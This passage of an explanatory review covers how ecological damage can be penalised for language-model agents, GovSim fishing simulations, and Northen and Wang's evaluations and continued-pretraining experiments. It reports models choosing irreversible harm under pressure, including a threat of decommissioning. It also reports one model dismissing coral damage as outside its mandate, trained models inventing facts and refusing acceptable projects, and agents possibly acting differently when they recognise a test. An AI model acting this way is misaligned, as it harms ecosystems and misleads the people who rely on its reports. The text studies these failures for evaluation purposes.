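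The planned comparison covered all four models and tested the effect of showing agents the cap. Among decisions in which the agent needed less than 30 units, showing the cap raised requests for exactly 30 from 2 to 16 out of 256 under the group instruction, and from 0 to 7 under the selfish one. With the norm, both counts fell to zero. The effect is small, but it suggests that a published fishing quota could lead a few agents to catch more than they otherwise would.

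A price can act as a penalty on a language model without any training. If an agent earns v(x) from using x units and pays p for each, its payoff is

v(x) − px

This is r − λd, where the damage d is the amount used and the penalty weight λ is the price. In reinforcement learning, subtracting the penalty changes the agent's policy over many episodes, and the agent needs no concept of a price. A language model in use has to read the price, work out what it implies and act on it straight away.

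On the GovSim lake, as on the two-boat lake, the penalty should equal the loss to the other agents. Once the group has caught its sustainable 50 tons, each extra ton leaves 2 fewer tons the next month. If the five agents would have split those 2 tons equally, the other four lose 1.6 tons in total, so the penalty for the extra ton should be equivalent to losing 1.6 tons of catch.

The designer could put this charge in the agents' instructions and revise it every month. But the charge would work only if the model calculates correctly and tries to maximise its payoff after the charge. When a reinforcement-learning agent initially ignores a penalty, it gets lower rewards, and training then changes its behaviour. A language model that misunderstands the charge may keep overfishing, because it isn't retrained on its payoffs.

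Software outside the model can avoid this weakness. For example, the model doesn't have to understand Overman and Bayati's calibrated penalty, though their tests on language models did not involve ecological damage.

### What models say about biology

Two researchers at Bioaligned Labs, a non-profit that one of them founded, have written three papers on attitudes to the living world.

In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave ten models 50 engineering problems, each with three biological sources of ideas and three synthetic ones. For a material stronger than carbon fibre, for example, the sources included the club of a mantis shrimp and a computer simulation of atoms. Each model estimated every source's chance of leading to a better solution, and its score was its average estimate for the biological sources minus its average for the synthetic ones.

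Scores ran from −0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to +0.22 for Claude Opus 4.5, which had helped write the problems. Northen and Wang then trained two small models on papers about biological problem-solving. Llama 3.2-3B's score rose from −0.141 to −0.009, a large effect (0.87 standard deviations), and Qwen2.5-3B's rose from −0.111 to −0.057, a medium one (0.58). The biggest drop on five tests of general ability was 2.4 percentage points.

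A model that prefers shrimp-inspired materials won't necessarily protect shrimp. It could rate biology highly as a source of ideas and still approve draining a marsh. The researchers' later paper, *Teach reality, not ethics*, abandoned this score because nobody had shown that it predicts behaviour, and because its result for one model was in the wrong direction.

### Ecological choices under pressure

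*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested decisions instead. In each scenario, at least one option benefits everyone and at least one does irreversible harm for a short-term gain. Each scenario appears at six levels of pressure, from a neutral request to a demand that combines several kinds of pressure.

They compared an ordinary model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with three versions that had received extra training on text about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another. The versions differed in how intensive that training was. The table shows how many times each chose the irreversible option in 22 scenarios:

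| Pressure | No extra training | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A single measure of success | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat of decommissioning | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The ordinary model looked perfectly safe at the two lowest pressure levels, so a test without pressure would have missed the problem. All three kinds of training helped. None of them changed the model's score on a 50-question sample of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although a sample that small can miss a loss of several percentage points. In 16 further scenarios where going ahead was the right choice, every version went ahead, so the training hadn't made the model refuse everything.

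Heavier training gave less protection, which surprised the researchers. The models ranked in the same order when they could reason in free text, and when a prompt told them to talk about sustainability but decide by the numbers. But these repeats used the same three trained models, so training them again might change the order. Updating the software that ran the ordinary model was alone enough to change its average rate of harmful choices from 25.0% to 19.6%, a shift about two thirds as large as the gap between the light and heavy versions.

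Northen and Wang also tested 21 widely available models. Two never chose the irreversible option, while the worst chose it about 93% of the time, averaged across the six levels. Claude models are in the best-performing group, but they also helped write the scenarios, which the researchers acknowledge may have given those models an advantage.

### Training on facts about dependence

*Teach reality, not ethics* describes the training method and applies it to more models. The training text includes 934 documents, each based on a real scientific paper, about how people and living systems depend on each other and the consequences of irreversible loss. The models learned from this text through *continued pretraining*, the same next-word prediction used in their original training. This continued pretraining used no rewards or penalties.

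The paper used two main tests. One is the set of forced choices under pressure. In the other, the model divides a production quota between a harmful source and a harmless one, with no list of options. The table gives results before and after training, with harmful choices averaged over the six pressure levels:

| Model | Harmful forced choices | Harmful allocations (of 300) | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
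| Llama-3.3-70B | 55% → 24% | 70 → 0 | 88% → 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56% → 6% | 105 → 3 | 84% → 84% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% → 5% | 11 → 0 (of 297) | unknown → 86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% → 0.4% | 109 → 85 | 84% → 84% |
| Phi-4 | 42% → 37% | 52 → 6 | 84% → 88% |

Some models did much better on one test than on the other. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B was almost perfect at forced choices but still made 85 harmful allocations, while Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. Either test alone would give a misleading picture of what the training had done.

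A small control experiment on one model suggests that the ecological content mattered. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text of the same length and style about costs that involve no living things. Without either training, the model found the option that was good for people, nature and AI in 22 of 40 scenarios. It found that option in 33 scenarios after the ecological training and in 17 after the control training.

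The most realistic test puts Qwen3.6-27B in the role of a risk analyst who approves or declines finance for building projects. Of the 47 proposals, 27 involve serious ecological harm that the text describes without naming. Drainable peat, for instance, appears as black, spongy ground that shakes underfoot. The model wrote three memos on each proposal. These are the shares of the harmful proposals that it declined:

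| Instructions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 99% | 74% |
| Maximise approved finance or face decommissioning | 16% | 72% |
| The same, plus instructions to talk green and act on the numbers | 4% | 53% |

Before training, the model could recognise ecological harm but mostly approved the harmful projects under pressure. In one memo it identified probable deep-sea coral and then called the concern irrelevant to its mandate. After training, pressure swayed its decisions much less. Without pressure it was slightly less strict than before, mostly because it approved some projects with conditions.

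The training had drawbacks that a general-knowledge exam wouldn't reveal. Other language models reviewed the trained model's responses and found invented facts, such as consultations that had never happened, in about a quarter of them, up from about a sixth before the training. They also flagged excessive caution on acceptable projects in one response in ten, up from one in thirty. The researchers had no control text for a model of this size, so other kinds of extra training might have had similar effects.

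### From short tests to long tasks

The analyst in these tests writes one memo at a time, and the memo has no consequences. A deployed agent might approve thirty small drainage schemes over a year, none alarming on its own, and together they could dry out a whole valley. A test that presents each decision separately can't show whether the agent would notice the cumulative damage. The agent might also behave differently if it recognised the scenario as a test, a risk that *Beyond the greenwash* acknowledges for this kind of evaluation.

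The tests also provide little evidence of how much task reward an agent loses when ecological damage is penalised. MMLU scores measure general ability, not losses such as the profit forgone when an overcautious analyst turns down good projects.

GovSim does follow the consequences of decisions, but its fish stock is unusual in doubling every month, so mistakes show up very quickly. If the group catches 51 tons a month instead of 50, the stock at the start of each month is 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38 tons, and the sixth month's catch empties the lake. An excess of 2% therefore causes an obvious decline that the agents can discuss and correct.

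Overfishing is much harder to notice when the stock grows slowly. Suppose a stock of 50 tonnes grows by at most 1.25 tonnes a year and agents catch 1.35 tonnes a year, an excess of 8%. After 12 years the stock has fallen by just over a tonne, which an ordinary fish survey could easily miss. The stock takes more than 180 years to run out. Agents that overfished by mistake would pass any 12-round test, and so would agents that noticed the decline and decided to ignore it.
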